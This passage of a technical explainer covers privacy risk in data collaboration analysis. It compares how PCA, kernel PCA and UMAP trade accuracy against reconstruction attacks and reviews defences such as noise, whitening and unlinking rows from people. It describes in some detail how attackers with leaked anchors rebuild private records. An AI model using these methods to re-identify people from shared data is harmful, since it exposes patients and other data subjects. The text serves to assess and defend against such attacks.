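These rates also depend on the alignment method. With LTI, PCA's accuracy on MNIST goes from 75.5% with 16 numbers to 75.1% with 64, while the label-match rate still rises by 20.2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rises by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Parties whose anchors have no labels can't use TSL, so they would take on the extra risk for almost no gain in accuracy.

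The exchange rates are most useful for finding the point at which more dimensions stop being worthwhile. A party cannot determine from them how much risk to accept, because a point of accuracy might be worth a great deal to a hospital screening for cancer and very little to a shop recommending films. The two scores also measure different things, since accuracy concerns new records and reconstruction risk concerns records the party has already uploaded.

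Because Suetake and colleagues tested only three values of *q*, that point could be at 16 or anywhere between 16 and 64. Imakura and colleagues used PCA at *q* = 25 with a different classifier and came within a percentage point of the accuracy on the pooled original data. This suggests that a party with similar digit data would have little reason to use a *q* much above 25.

### Where the trade-off breaks down

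If accuracy and risk always rose together, a party could only exchange one for the other. The experiment contains several exceptions.

As *q* increases, PCA's accuracy levels off while its reconstruction risk keeps rising, for the reasons given in the section on PCA. At *q* = 64 on MNIST, its label-match rate is probably already close to the maximum.

UMAP's scores hardly change when *q* rises from 16 to 64. On MNIST, accuracy goes from 59.4% to 59.8% and the label-match rate from 15.9% to 15.3%. This is probably because UMAP builds its neighbour graph from the original records before it uses *q*. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) points out that the graph has no particular number of dimensions, and that fitting it into a fixed number loses information. More dimensions let the layout fit the graph better but can't restore what the graph left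 out. A party that uses UMAP therefore can't fix poor accuracy by raising *q*.

Some settings are also worse than others on both scores. The comparisons below use the better of each setting's two alignment methods.

On MNIST at *q* = 4, UMAP has higher accuracy than PCA (45.7% against 40.8%) and a lower label-match rate (14.3% against 26.7%). It also beats kernel PCA. A party that can send only four numbers per digit would have no reason to use PCA or kernel PCA, though 45.7% accuracy may be too low to justify sharing the data at all.

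On MNIST, kernel PCA at *q* = 64 does worse than PCA at *q* = 16 on both scores, with lower accuracy (75.3% against 82.4%) and a higher label-match rate (68.4% against 63.2%). On Fashion-MNIST, kernel PCA does better on both scores at the same values of *q* if both methods use KTI with TSL. Its accuracy is 71.7% against 70.9%, and its label-match rate is 45.4% against 55.7%.

The Fashion-MNIST result is less clear-cut when PCA uses LTI, the better alignment. LTI raises PCA's accuracy at *q* = 16 to 72.1%, which is 0.4 points above kernel PCA. That difference is within the margin of error, and kernel PCA's label-match rate is ten points lower. PCA at *q* = 64 is only 0.8 points more accurate than kernel PCA, and its label-match rate is 23.3 points higher.

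With these attacks, a party that cares mostly about accuracy would therefore choose PCA at *q* = 16 for the digits and kernel PCA at *q* = 64 for the clothing. It could not have predicted this from the descriptions of the methods, so it has to test them on its own type of data.

### Why the attacks may understate the risk

A stronger attack could change the ranking of the methods by raising some label-match rates much more than others. On MNIST, UMAP's rate could rise much further than that of PCA at *q* = 64, which is already near its maximum.

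The leak gave the attacker 300 of the 1,000 anchors, but a colluding party could hand over all of them. The attacker could then calculate a PCA map almost perfectly and would have more than three times as many examples to learn the nonlinear maps from.

**The leaked classes were not the target classes.** Both linear attacks rebuild each image as the average leaked image plus a weighted mix of the differences between leaked images. A rebuilt 7 is therefore made entirely from 0s, 1s and 2s. Even so, 83.4% of the digits were recognisable with PCA at *q* = 64. Clothing should be harder, because a sandal has little in common with a T-shirt or trousers, and the label-match rates on Fashion-MNIST are indeed lower for PCA and kernel PCA.

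*Difficulty in estimating visual information from randomly sampled images* (2020) describes a fuller design, in which the attacker knows the reduction matrix and learns a linear reversal from its own images. These either share the classes and distribution of the target images or differ in both, and the attack generally works better the more closely the two sets match. Suetake and colleagues tested only the case with different classes, which is usually harder for the attacker, to find out whether a leak of some classes exposes the others. For PCA it clearly does. But their anchors covered all ten classes equally, so an attacker who obtained 300 of them at random would have about 30 examples of each class.

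Which classes the decoder was trained on matters most for UMAP, which tends to place each class in its own region. A decoder trained only on the regions for 0, 1 and 2 has no information about what lies elsewhere. An attacker with anchors from every class could average the ones nearest to a private record. The joint classifier identified the class from UMAP uploads about 60% of the time, so this attack could plausibly have a label-match rate closer to 60% than to 15%.

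The attacker might still have rebuilt only a typical 7, not any individual's handwriting. But much of UMAP's apparent advantage would then have come from which classes were leaked.

**The only nonlinear attack was weak.** Linear regression or the pseudoinverse was the best attack in 17 of the 18 settings. The neural network was best in the remaining one, where the label-match rate was no higher than for always naming one class. The network trained on only 240 of the 300 pairs, because the rest were used to decide when to stop training. That is very little data for a network with about 103,000 weights at *q* = 16. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well linear attacks reverse nonlinear maps, and their poor results are unsurprising.

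A better decoder can reverse kernel PCA well. N'konzi and Klus's learned regression reconstructed data from kernel PCA with a lower error than PCA's own reconstruction. Their kernel was wide, which made their map closer to PCA than a typical kernel PCA map, but their result gives little reason to rely on the 9-point gap between PCA and kernel PCA on MNIST at *q* = 16.

The 350 rebuilt images can't all be one party's records, because a party with 100 images has about ten of each class and the test used 50 of each. Some must have come from other parties or from outside the private data. A party fits its PCA map to its own records, so the map usually preserves those records better than other images. An attack on the party's own images might therefore be somewhat more successful than these rates suggest.

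Both collections contain simple greyscale images of 784 pixels, centred on a plain background. Sixteen numbers describe a digit fairly well but would describe a colour photograph or a genome much less well, so the values of *q* at which accuracy levels off here don't carry over to other data.

### Accuracy without a local baseline

The most serious weakness of the accuracy figures is that Suetake and colleagues did not report, for this experiment, how accurate a party would be using only its own data. They also gave the accuracy on pooled originals only as a range over different numbers of parties, from 68.0% with 200 pooled images to 94.1% with 6,400 on MNIST, and from 65.6% to 84.4% on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy for the 1,000 images in this experiment lies within these ranges.

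The lower ends of these ranges give a rough upper limit for the local baseline. If the forest reaches 68.0% with 200 original digits, a party with 100 should do no better. On MNIST, PCA reaches 82.4% at *q* = 16 and kernel PCA reaches 75.3% at *q* = 64, both well above the limit. Kernel PCA at *q* = 16 is level with it. On Fashion-MNIST, PCA and kernel PCA exceed the limit at both *q* = 16 and *q* = 64. UMAP stays below it in every setting, with best results of 59.8% on MNIST and 61.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

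UMAP could still beat local training, because the true local baseline may be well below the limit, but the table doesn't show that UMAP does. Suetake and colleagues conclude that UMAP offers a favourable balance between accuracy and reconstruction risk. This holds only if the joint model is better than what each party could train alone. Otherwise, a party accepts a risk, however small, for no benefit.

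A party working alone can also choose a better classifier. With kernel ridge regression, Imakura and colleagues got 75.5% accuracy from 100 digits, more than any UMAP collaboration in the table and about the same as the best kernel PCA collaboration. The comparison is not quite fair, since the joint model might also do better with kernel ridge regression.

It is also unclear which data the classifier was trained on. Suetake and colleagues describe a protocol that stacks the aligned records of all ten parties into one table for the analyst. In their description of the experiments, however, each party trains a classifier on its own aligned records, and the reported accuracy is the average over the parties. If the second description is right, each forest was trained on only 100 private images, and the gain came from the alignment and the anchors, not from the other parties' records.

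The numbers fit the first description better. With LTI, which doesn't use the anchors' labels, PCA at *q* = 16 reached 75.5% on MNIST. A forest trained on 100 compressed digits is unlikely to beat one trained on 200 originals by 7.5 points, though it could, because forests can learn more easily from 16 informative columns than from 784 pixels.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the task, as in Suetake and colleagues' regression tests on CT slices and indoor positions, which included no attacks. The figures are typical errors with the best alignment for each method, so lower is better.

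| Task | Party alone | PCA | Kernel PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices | 13.0 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 12.1 |
| Indoor latitude | 28.5 | 18.0 | 43.7 | 22.9 |

PCA was the best method on both tasks. Kernel PCA was nearly as good on the CT slices, where it closed 54% of the gap between local training and pooling, but it was far worse than local training on the indoor positions. The strongest evidence that collaborating with UMAP can be worthwhile is that it beat local training on both tasks, though it closed only 38% of the gap on the indoor positions and gained little on the CT slices.

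### Other studies that vary *q*

Few studies measure both accuracy and reconstruction for several values of *q*. The closest match is *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, which compared 2 and 64 dimensions on the same two sets of images. The paper introduced the version of UMAP that uses a neural network and did not study attacks. But after training the network on UMAP's loss alone, it trained a separate decoder to turn the layout back into images, as an attacker with a very large leak would.

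The setting was much easier for both sides than a data collaboration, because a single map covered 50,000 training images of all classes and no alignment was needed. The table gives the accuracy of a five-nearest-neighbour classifier, and the mean squared error per pixel on images that the map and decoder had not seen.

| Images and method | Accuracy at *q* = 2 | Accuracy at *q* = 64 | Error at *q* = 2 | Error at *q* = 64 |
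|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PCA | 42.0% | 97.3% | 0.0557 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, parametric UMAP | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.0374 | 0.0313 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PCA | 50.6% | 85.7% | 0.0461 | 0.0104 |
| Fashion-MNIST, parametric UMAP | 74.1% | 78.8% | 0.0266 | 0.0241 |

The results agree with those of Suetake and colleagues on the effect of increasing *q*. Between 2 and 64 dimensions, PCA's reconstruction error on MNIST fell by 84%, while UMAP's fell by only 16% and UMAP's accuracy barely changed. At 64 dimensions, an image was much harder to reconstruct from UMAP output than from PCA output.

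At two dimensions the order reverses, and the decoder rebuilt digits better from UMAP than from PCA, with an error of 0.0374 against 0.0557. Always guessing the average digit gives an error of about 0.067, so UMAP removed 44% of that error and PCA 17%. In the experiment with ten parties, however, UMAP at *q* = 4 had the lowest label-match rate on MNIST. The two studies differ in *q* and in how they measure reconstruction, but the most important difference is probably which examples the attacker had. A decoder that has seen every class can tell from a record's position that it is a 7 and draw a typical 7. This supports the suspicion that the leaked classes made UMAP look safer than it is at small *q*.

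UMAP also loses much less accuracy in this setting. With 64 dimensions, it was only 0.5 points behind PCA on MNIST, compared with 26 points in the collaboration. This may be partly because each party in the collaboration had only 100 images, very few for finding meaningful neighbours, and the analyst had to align ten different layouts. Parties with more images might therefore get better accuracy from UMAP, but no one has tested this together with the reconstruction risk.

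Neither PCA nor parametric UMAP gave good accuracy on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. At 64 dimensions, accuracy was 37.7% with PCA and 25.2% with parametric UMAP, compared with 10% for guessing. PCA's reconstruction error fell from 0.0370 to 0.0084 as the number of dimensions *q* rose from 2 to 64, so PCA kept much of the information an attacker needs to reconstruct a photograph, though little of what this classifier needs to classify it.

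The same study also trained a version of parametric UMAP whose network learned to rebuild the images while it learned the layout. At 64 dimensions on MNIST, this version had a reconstruction error of 0.0027, less than a tenth of the error without the extra training and under a third of PCA's. The extra training barely changed accuracy. The name "UMAP" and the value of *q* are therefore not enough to judge how easily the reduced data can be reversed.

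Lumbut and Ponnoprat, in contrast, found PCA easier to reverse than UMAP in two dimensions, but their attacker had no leaked pairs from the real layout. Together, the studies suggest that UMAP's protection at small *q* depends mainly on whether the attacker has good examples of the map's inputs and outputs. UMAP's advantage over PCA is more robust at *q* = 64, because it remained even when the decoder had 50,000 examples.

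Nguyen and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and reconstruction risk in one test. They reduced face photographs from the GENKI dataset to between one and seven dimensions and trained a classifier to recognise the facial expression. Accuracy rose from 77% to 91% as the number of dimensions grew, while the distance between the original and rebuilt faces stayed between 0.037 and 0.039.

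This doesn't contradict the results for PCA, because their compression learned from the labels and a simulated attacker, so it could use the extra dimensions for the expression rather than the rest of the face. But the distances come from the same type of attacker that the compression trained against, and a different type might do better.

Access-control tests on the AT&T faces suggest that the number of classes affects how soon accuracy levels off. With each image reduced to seven numbers, accuracy was 96% when the system only decided whether to admit a person. It was 90% with four levels of access and 81% with eight. A party predicting a yes-or-no diagnosis may therefore reach its maximum accuracy at a smaller *q* than the ten-class image tests suggest.

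Studies of other kinds of data confirm that how much the reduced data reveals can vary widely between methods at the same *q*. *Compressed representation of brain genetic transcription* measured how well several methods could restore maps of gene activity from different numbers of dimensions. The number of dimensions affected the error less for autoencoders (neural networks that learn to compress and restore data) than for the other methods. Reducing *q* would therefore protect a party less if it used an autoencoder than if it used PCA.

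*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tried to reconstruct texts from their embeddings, the vectors that commercial language models produce to represent them. The model with the most dimensions, 1,536, allowed the most exact reconstructions. But on paraphrased instructions, a model with 768 dimensions leaked more than one with 1,024, scoring 24.4 against 13.8 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap. The models also differed in their training, so the study could not isolate the effect of the number of dimensions. That would require varying the number of dimensions within a single model, as Suetake and colleagues did for each of their three reductions.

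## Lowering the risk by other means

Besides setting *q*, a party can choose what its *q* numbers describe, leave out the records that are easiest to rebuild, add noise, or make uploaded rows harder to link to people. These measures protect against different attackers, and some of them fail once the analyst has the anchors.

### Reductions that use the labels

PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they separate the classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions along which the class averages lie far apart compared with the spread within each class. For two classes with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a within-class covariance matrix *S*, the direction is

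*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₂).

Suppose a party records two laboratory values for equal numbers of healthy and sick patients. Healthy patients average (10, 12) and sick ones (12, 10). Within each group, both values have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. PCA keeps the sum of the two values, which varies most but averages 22 in both groups. LDA keeps their difference. If the values follow a normal distribution within each group, an attacker who has the map and the averages gets these squared errors:

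| What the party sends | Best accuracy | Error without the labels | Error with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compressed data | – | 12 | 10 |
| One PCA number | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| One LDA number | 92% | 9 | 9 |

The analyst in data collaboration analysis always has the labels, so the last column applies. The PCA upload lowers the analyst's error from 10 to 1, while the LDA upload lowers it only to 9.

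The example favors LDA. If the classes differed mainly along the direction with the most variation, both methods would keep roughly the same value for each patient and leak about the same amount of information. An LDA score can also reveal more than the label does, since a patient who scores far on the sick side may have a more advanced disease.

LDA produces at most one fewer direction than there are classes, so at most nine for digits and one for a yes-or-no diagnosis. It also works poorly for parties with few records. If a party has 100 digits of 784 pixels each, *S* has no inverse, and there are directions along which all of the party's 7s coincide. A classifier trained on such data would separate the training digits perfectly but not new ones. Analysts usually run PCA first or add a constant to the diagonal of *S* to avoid this. A party whose records all belong to one class, as in the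 molecule tests, can't use LDA.

Imakura and colleagues list supervised reductions among the permitted maps, but their 2021 experiments used only PCA. It is therefore unclear how much LDA would improve the trade-off on real data in this protocol.

### Training the reduction against an attacker

A party can also train a neural network to keep the classes and resist reconstruction at the same time. The best-known early attempt is AutoGAN-DRP, the 2019 method with which Nguyen and colleagues compressed face photographs for access control. It trains four networks in turn:

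1. A reconstructor learns to rebuild the faces from the compressed numbers, as an attacker would.
2. A discriminator learns to tell the rebuilt faces from random images scattered around the average face.
3. A classifier learns to predict the label from the compressed numbers.
4. The generator, which does the compressing, learns to help the classifier while making the other two networks fail.

The generator minimises *αL*_C − *βL*_D − *γL*_R plus a penalty tied to the required distance ε, where *L*_C, *L*_D and *L*_R are the errors of the classifier, discriminator and reconstructor. When the discriminator fails, the rebuilt faces look like the average face, regardless of who was photographed.

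With only seven numbers per photograph, accuracy on Yale B was 96% with four levels of access and 97% with eight. On GENKI, Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, AutoGAN-DRP, with Generative Adversarial Privacy, which distorts an image but sends it at full size. At the same average distance from the originals, accuracy in recognising facial expressions was at least 77% with AutoGAN-DRP and 72% with Generative Adversarial Privacy. The comparison is loose because the distance is measured to an attacker's reconstruction for AutoGAN-DRP and to the distorted image itself for Generative Adversarial Privacy.

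The method gave its users little control over privacy. When Nguyen and colleagues varied ε, the distance stayed between 0.059 and 0.063 on Yale B and between 0.03839 and 0.03841 on AT&T. The printed penalty, max(0, distance − ε), grows when the distance exceeds ε, which is the reverse of the privacy requirement and may be a misprint.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the simulated attacker was a small network trained on at most a few thousand faces, with no image generator. But the attacker held both the reduction network and the training data, which is more than a level 5 attacker gets from the anchors.

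Adversarial training would also be hard to use in data collaboration analysis, because a hundred records are very few for training four networks. If the parties instead trained one network on public data and shared it, they would lose the protection of separate maps. A party that tries adversarial training should test the result with a different type of attacker from the one it trained against.

### Leaving out the records that are easiest to rebuild

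A party can attack its own data to find the records that are easiest to rebuild, then leave them out of the upload. Imakura and colleagues tested this with ten parties that each held 100 digits, using 25 PCA dimensions. They removed every digit that an attacker with the map and the party's average could rebuild to within a given share of its length.

| Removed if rebuilt to within | Digits left per party | Joint accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
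|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 100 | 92.8% | 96% |
| 1% | 97.5 | 92.8% | 96% |
| 10% | 76.9 | 91.7% | 90% |
| 20% | 56.4 | 90.3% | 82% |
| 30% | 39.4 | 88.7% | 73% |
| 40% | 25.8 | 86.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 16.0 | 81.4% | 33% |

A party training alone reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for training on all the original data pooled. Removing the 2.5% of digits that were easiest to reconstruct did not measurably reduce accuracy. With only 16 digits left per party, the joint model was still 5.9 points more accurate than local training.

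Dropping a record protects only the person it describes. After the 1% cut, about 20 of the remaining 97.5 digits could still be rebuilt to within 10% of their length. The threshold also holds only against an attacker who fills the discarded directions with the average. Zhang and colleagues trained a denoiser that recovers much more from 25 PCA numbers, so a party should use the strongest attack it can run to choose which records to drop.

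The party must also keep the map it fitted before dropping any records. If it refitted PCA to only 16 records and kept 25 dimensions, the reduction would discard nothing, and an attacker could rebuild all 16 perfectly. The minimum error in the 2021 test matched the threshold at almost every setting, which suggests that Imakura and colleagues did not refit the map.

In medical data, the easiest records to rebuild may be the unusual ones, like patient A in the five-patient example. Dropping them could remove the rare cases the hospitals wanted to learn about. A test on digits would not reveal this problem because the ten classes are similar in size. Imakura and colleagues also suggest building the minimum distance into the reduction as a constraint, which would let a party keep all its records, but they did not test this.

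### Noise on the records

A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Local differential privacy applies the same limit to each record separately, so a party adds noise before any data leave its machines. A smaller ε is safer here, unlike in ε-DR privacy, where ε is a distance.

The guarantee limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record is in the data. If the attacker accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, it can correctly identify at most 14% of the people in the data at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the limit is 95%, so the guarantee rules out very little.

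The usual way to meet the requirement is to add Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise. Its scale is the range of the released number divided by ε. For the five patients, whose PCA numbers were 20, −5, −5, −5 and −5, the range is 25. At ε = 3, the scale is 8.3 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 12, so Patient A's 20 could easily be released as 8 or 32.

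A party that releases *q* numbers per record must split ε among them, so the noise in each number grows in proportion to *q*. Going from 4 to 16 dimensions quadruples the noise in each number. With this kind of noise, a larger *q* can therefore lower accuracy even when the extra dimensions carry useful information.

Yamashiro, Omote and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Application of Differential Privacy to Data Collaboration*, added differential privacy to data collaboration analysis with PCA. They report performance comparable to federated learning with differential privacy. According to Nosaka and colleagues, this approach adds noise to the compressed records but keeps the compressed anchors exact for alignment.

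Adding noise to the records protects them against a level 5 attacker, because the guarantee for the records doesn't depend on keeping the map secret. But a PCA map is calculated from the private records, so it can reveal information about them, as the five-patient map does about patient A. For a guarantee that covers the whole upload, the party also needs a map that is differentially private or that doesn't depend on its records. Imakura and colleagues mention private versions of PCA and LDA for this purpose.

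#### Noise before or after the reduction

Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Clustering Algorithm and Parameter Selection for Collaborative Population Stratification*, compared places to add the noise. The parties in their study hold genetic data and want to group people by ancestry. Each party sends its two leading PCA directions to a server, which combines them into a common map and sends it back. All parties use that map, so there are no anchors and the noise is the only protection.

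The tests used two public collections, one with 942 people and 28,396 genetic variants and the other with 600 people and about 37,000 variants. At ε = 3, both pipelines with PCA scored up to 0.71 on a combined measure of how compact and well separated the groups were. Adding noise to the full data without PCA scored at most 0.33 on the first collection and 0.25 on the second.

PCA also made membership inference less successful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack identified about 20% of members when noise was added after PCA, about 35% when it was added before, and even more without PCA. These results are for one simple attack, which looks for the closest released row, and they are far below the 95% that ε = 3 permits.

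The clustering scores are hard to interpret. The best clustering methods have scores identical to the last digit whether the noise is added before or after PCA, although the two pipelines add very different amounts of noise. This suggests that the final scores come from data without noise. The paper is also inconsistent about ε. One passage divides it among the released numbers, but another gives each number the full amount. If each of 28,396 variants had its own ε of 3, the total for one person would be about 85,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

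Two steps also fall outside the formal guarantee. The parties send their local PCA directions without noise, and they set the scale of the noise from the range of their own data. The five patients show the problem with the second step. With the map held fixed, the range is 25 with patient A and zero without A, because the other four all have −5. Any noise in the upload would therefore reveal that someone like A is in the data. A party should instead set the range in advance from general knowledge, such as the valid limits of a measurement, and clip values outside it.

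#### How an analyst averages noise away

Noise hides an individual's value better than it hides patterns shared by many people. Segalini and colleagues showed this using confidential targets to which the owner had added independent noise. A model trained to predict the noisy targets from public inputs learned their expected values, because the noise averaged out. Its predictions reduced the attacker's error to 5% of the error from guessing the midpoint of the range, and to less than 1% on some datasets.

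In data collaboration analysis, the analyst can average all the compressed 7s from one party. Averaging ten of them reduces the noise to about a third of that in a single row. This gives the analyst a good estimate of the party's typical 7 but little information about how a particular 7 differs from it. A similar average may expose a small group of patients who closely resemble each other.

### Noise on the compressed anchors

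Adding noise to the records lowers accuracy because the classifier learns from them. In August 2026, Nosaka and colleagues proposed adding noise to the compressed anchors instead and sending the records without it. This noise is meant to stop an analyst who colludes with a party from calculating every party's rotation exactly.

In their protocol, the anchor matrix *A* satisfies *A*ᵀ*A* = *I*, and party *i* multiplies it by its secret rotation *O*ᵢ. It then adds Gaussian noise *W*ᵢ with standard deviation *v*. Leaving aside the secret shift, the attacker can calculate

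*A*ᵀ*B*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ + *vA*ᵀ*W*ᵢ.

The first term is the rotation the attacker is trying to recover, and the second is an error with standard deviation *v* in every entry. A rotation in 400 dimensions has entries of about 0.05, so at *v* = 0.05 the error is as large as the entries themselves. The attacker can remove part of the error by replacing the result with the nearest rotation matrix.

If the parties added more anchors of the same size, an attacker could average the noise away. Fixing *A*ᵀ*A* prevents this because each anchor gets smaller as the number of anchors grows, so the error stays the same.

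The analyst has to align the parties using the same noisy anchors, without knowing *A*. It looks for one rotation per party that brings the noisy tables as close as possible to a common template. It computes *B*ᵢᵀ*B*ⱼ for every pair of tables, arranges these products as the blocks of one large matrix, and finds that matrix's leading eigenvectors. It then replaces each party's block of the eigenvectors with the nearest rotation.

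The approach probably works because a classifier needs only rough agreement between the parties, while recognising a face requires fine detail. Each party's own rows also keep their exact distances from one another.

#### Accuracy at the same identity linkage

Nosaka and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on the CelebA and VGGFace2 face collections. Ten parties each held photographs of 100 people, with each photograph reduced to 400 numbers by a public map, and the joint model predicted whether the person was smiling. For each kind of noise, the researchers collected 20 random draws in each of five bands of identity linkage, where chance is 10%. The table shows how many points higher balanced accuracy was with noise on the anchors than with noise on the records.

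| Identity linkage | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | +7.4 | +5.0 |
| 15–25% | +8.7 | +1.9 |
| 25–35% | +2.7 | +0.6 |
| 35–45% | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| 45% and above | +0.3 | −0.4 |

On CelebA with linkage under 15%, accuracy was 71.15% with noise on the anchors and 63.75% with noise on the records. The advantage of adding noise to the anchors disappears on VGGFace2 at about 35% linkage and nearly disappears on CelebA above 45%. At these higher linkage rates, there is so little noise that neither kind lowers accuracy much, and the attacker recognises a large share of the people.

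The baselines matter most in the lowest band, where protection is strictest. On VGGFace2, a party working alone reached 71.89% accuracy, compared with 68.62% for collaboration with noise on the records and 73.65% with noise on the anchors. The parties could also skip alignment and send their separately rotated records without anchors, which leaves a colluding party nothing to disclose about the others' rotations. That gave 72.90% on VGGFace2 and 69.06% on CelebA, and noisy anchors beat it by only 0.8 and 2.1 points, respectively.

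Noisy anchors improve accuracy more when more parties collaborate. At 50 parties, accuracy without alignment fell to 61.18% on CelebA and 67.65% on VGGFace2, because the model was trained on 50 incompatible encodings. With noisy anchors and linkage under 15%, accuracy was 70.31% on CelebA and 73.24% on VGGFace2. If the parties accept a linkage of 15% or more, accuracy also rises with each increase in the number of parties. Going from 2 to 50 parties added about 9 points on CelebA and 4 to 6 on VGGFace2.

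#### What the noisy anchors leave open

Nosaka and colleagues measured linkage with one attack, which replaces the noisy estimate with the nearest rotation. This attack was the best of three on average, but in a separate comparison over 500 noise levels, one of the other two beat it in 26% of the draws on CelebA and 45% on VGGFace2. An attacker who could tell which estimate was best would do somewhat better than the published figures.

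A stronger attack than any of the three may also be possible. The compressed records contain no noise, so their directions of greatest variation are exact. An attacker with similar public faces could match those directions to the public ones, as in a level 3 attack, and use the noisy anchors to determine the unknown signs.

The protocol has no record-level guarantee either. Nosaka and colleagues state that noise on the anchors alone does not provide differential privacy, because the protocol preserves the exact distances between a party's records. They tested only rotations of data that a public map had already reduced, so it is unknown whether the advantage carries over to private PCA maps or to UMAP.

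### Removing clues from the uploaded records

A party can weaken level 2 and level 3 attacks without adding noise. Both attacks rely on the data varying more in some directions than in others. Suppose three PCA columns have variances of 60, 25 and 10. If the party divides them by their standard deviations (7.7, 5 and 3.2), all three have a variance of 1. After a secret rotation, an attacker who runs PCA on the upload finds no direction that stands out. This step, called whitening, doesn't reduce accuracy if the analyst aligns the data with LTI, because LTI depends only on the space that a party's columns span. It would cause problems for alignment methods that allow only rotations.

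Whitened data can still have a recognisable shape, such as a long tail on one side. Segalini and colleagues therefore designed an encoding that subtracts what public inputs can predict and reshapes each column towards a normal distribution before whitening. It then rotates the result and scales every row to length 1, which hides how unusual each record is. In their tests, attackers who knew only the valid range did no better than guessing the midpoint.

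Whitening does not protect against attackers who have matching pairs of original and encoded records. The encoding is one fixed function, so an attacker with enough leaked anchors could learn to reverse it. Plain labels also give the analyst approximate pairs, one for each class. Whitening is worth doing because it has so little downside, but a party that expects collusion can't rely on it.

### Breaking the link between rows and people

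Someone may be able to identify the person behind an uploaded row without reconstructing the record. *Non-readily identifiable data collaboration analysis for multiple datasets including personal information* (Imakura, Sakurai and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem because privacy laws in the EU, California and Japan also cover data that identify people indirectly. It calls a dataset "readily identifiable" if someone has or can make a key that correctly matches its rows to the people they describe.

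The ordinary protocol does not meet this definition. Row 12 of the upload corresponds to row 12 of the party's own table, so the row number is a key. The party can remove that key by shuffling the rows before uploading and deleting the shuffle order, but it still needs its reduction map to classify new patients. With the map, it can compress patient A's record again, get 20, and look for the row with 20 in the upload.

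Imakura and colleagues prove that a dataset is always readily identifiable if the holder of the original data has the function used to produce the dataset from them. The same reasoning applies to encrypted data, since someone has the encryption function. Ready identifiability therefore depends on whether anyone can match the rows to the originals, not on how hard the data are to read.

Their solution has three parts:

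- Each party shuffles its rows and deletes the order.
- Each party deletes its reduction map. To make this possible, they borrow from an interpretable version of the protocol, which gives each party a model that works directly on original features.
- Each party uses a map that it cannot rebuild. Ordinary PCA would not do, because running it again on the same records gives the same map. The map needs a random ingredient that the party also deletes.

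On a hospital dataset, this version was nine percentage points more accurate than local analysis and performed about as well as an analysis of the pooled original data.

Deleting the map mainly protects against people inside a party, or anyone who later breaks into its systems. If the party keeps the original anchors and a copy of its upload, which includes the compressed anchors, it can recalculate a linear map from the two, so it should delete the copy as well. The analyst still has the compressed anchors, however, and can recalculate the map if a colluding party supplies the originals.

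Once the link is deleted, nobody can find a patient's row, so a hospital could no longer correct an error in the upload or withdraw the data of a patient who changes their mind.

Shuffling also leaves the labels in place. If a hospital has only one patient with a certain diagnosis, the label alone identifies that patient's row. Imakura and colleagues add that a close approximation of a person's features can also identify them. A level 5 attacker who accurately rebuilds a patient's age, sex and blood values could therefore find the patient in another dataset, even if the shared rows were shuffled.

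## Choosing a method and dimension step by step

A party cannot take back a release, because the analyst keeps the compressed records. Before uploading, the party can test and correct everything else, from the assumed attacker to the value of *q*. The upload is the seventh of the procedure's eight steps.

### Step 1: fix the attacker

The parties write down who will hold the original anchors, how they will exchange them, and which similar records the analyst could obtain. Nosaka and colleagues define a convenient worst case, in which the attacker sees every upload, knows the protocol and the type of map, and has one party's original records and map. In data collaboration analysis, this attacker also has all the anchors.

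A party should ask whether it can check each assumption that weakens the attacker. It can confirm that it deleted its own copy of the anchors, but not that nine other organisations deleted theirs. People go wrong here by assuming that the attacker follows the protocol. Under the protocol, the analyst has no anchors, but the uploads may stay on its server for years, and one leak in that time is enough to bring the two together.

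### Step 2: measure local accuracy

The party trains the best model it can on its own records and tests it on records it held back. The result is uncertain when there are few test records. If a model classifies 65 of 100 test records correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a joint model that scores 3 points higher may be no better. A weak local model makes the collaboration look more useful than it is.

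A second baseline is what the parties could achieve by sharing less. In *Estimating Covariate-adjusted Survival Curve in Distributed Data Environment using Data Collaboration Quasi-Experiment*, Toyoda, Kawamata and colleagues (2025) estimated the shares of treated and untreated patients who survive over time. To make the two groups comparable, they paired treated patients with untreated ones who had been about equally likely to receive the treatment.

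They also tried a simpler method in which each institution pairs its own patients and sends only their treatment, survival time and outcome. On 5,735 critically ill patients divided among three institutions, data collaboration analysis and the simpler method both came within about 0.7 percentage points of the survival curve for treated patients in the pooled data. A single institution working alone was 1.8 points off. On 167 lung cancer patients, data collaboration analysis was 4.0 points off and the simpler method 5.2. The large institutions would therefore have gained almost nothing by also uploading compressed records.

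### Step 3: set an accuracy floor and a risk ceiling

The accuracy floor is the local accuracy plus the smallest gain that would matter in practice. If a clinic's own model is right 62% of the time and the clinic would need a gain of five percentage points to change how it works, its floor is 67%.

The party should define the ceiling in terms of the harm it wants to avoid. For blood tests, the ceiling might be that an attacker can reconstruct the results of no more than 1% of patients to within 10% of their true values. The party should check that the ceiling is above what an attacker could achieve without the upload, because no release can meet a ceiling below that level.

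Both numbers should be written down before testing begins. A party that chooses its limit on reconstruction risk after seeing the scores can easily set it just high enough to accept the most accurate candidate.

### Step 4: try candidates on stand-in data

The parties need public records with the same columns as their own. They can divide and compress these public records as often as they like, but the split should match how the real data is divided among the parties, because the results depend on the split. Nakayama and colleagues divided one hospital's records among simulated hospitals in several ways: at random, in unequal amounts, with different shares of treated patients, and by grouping similar patients.

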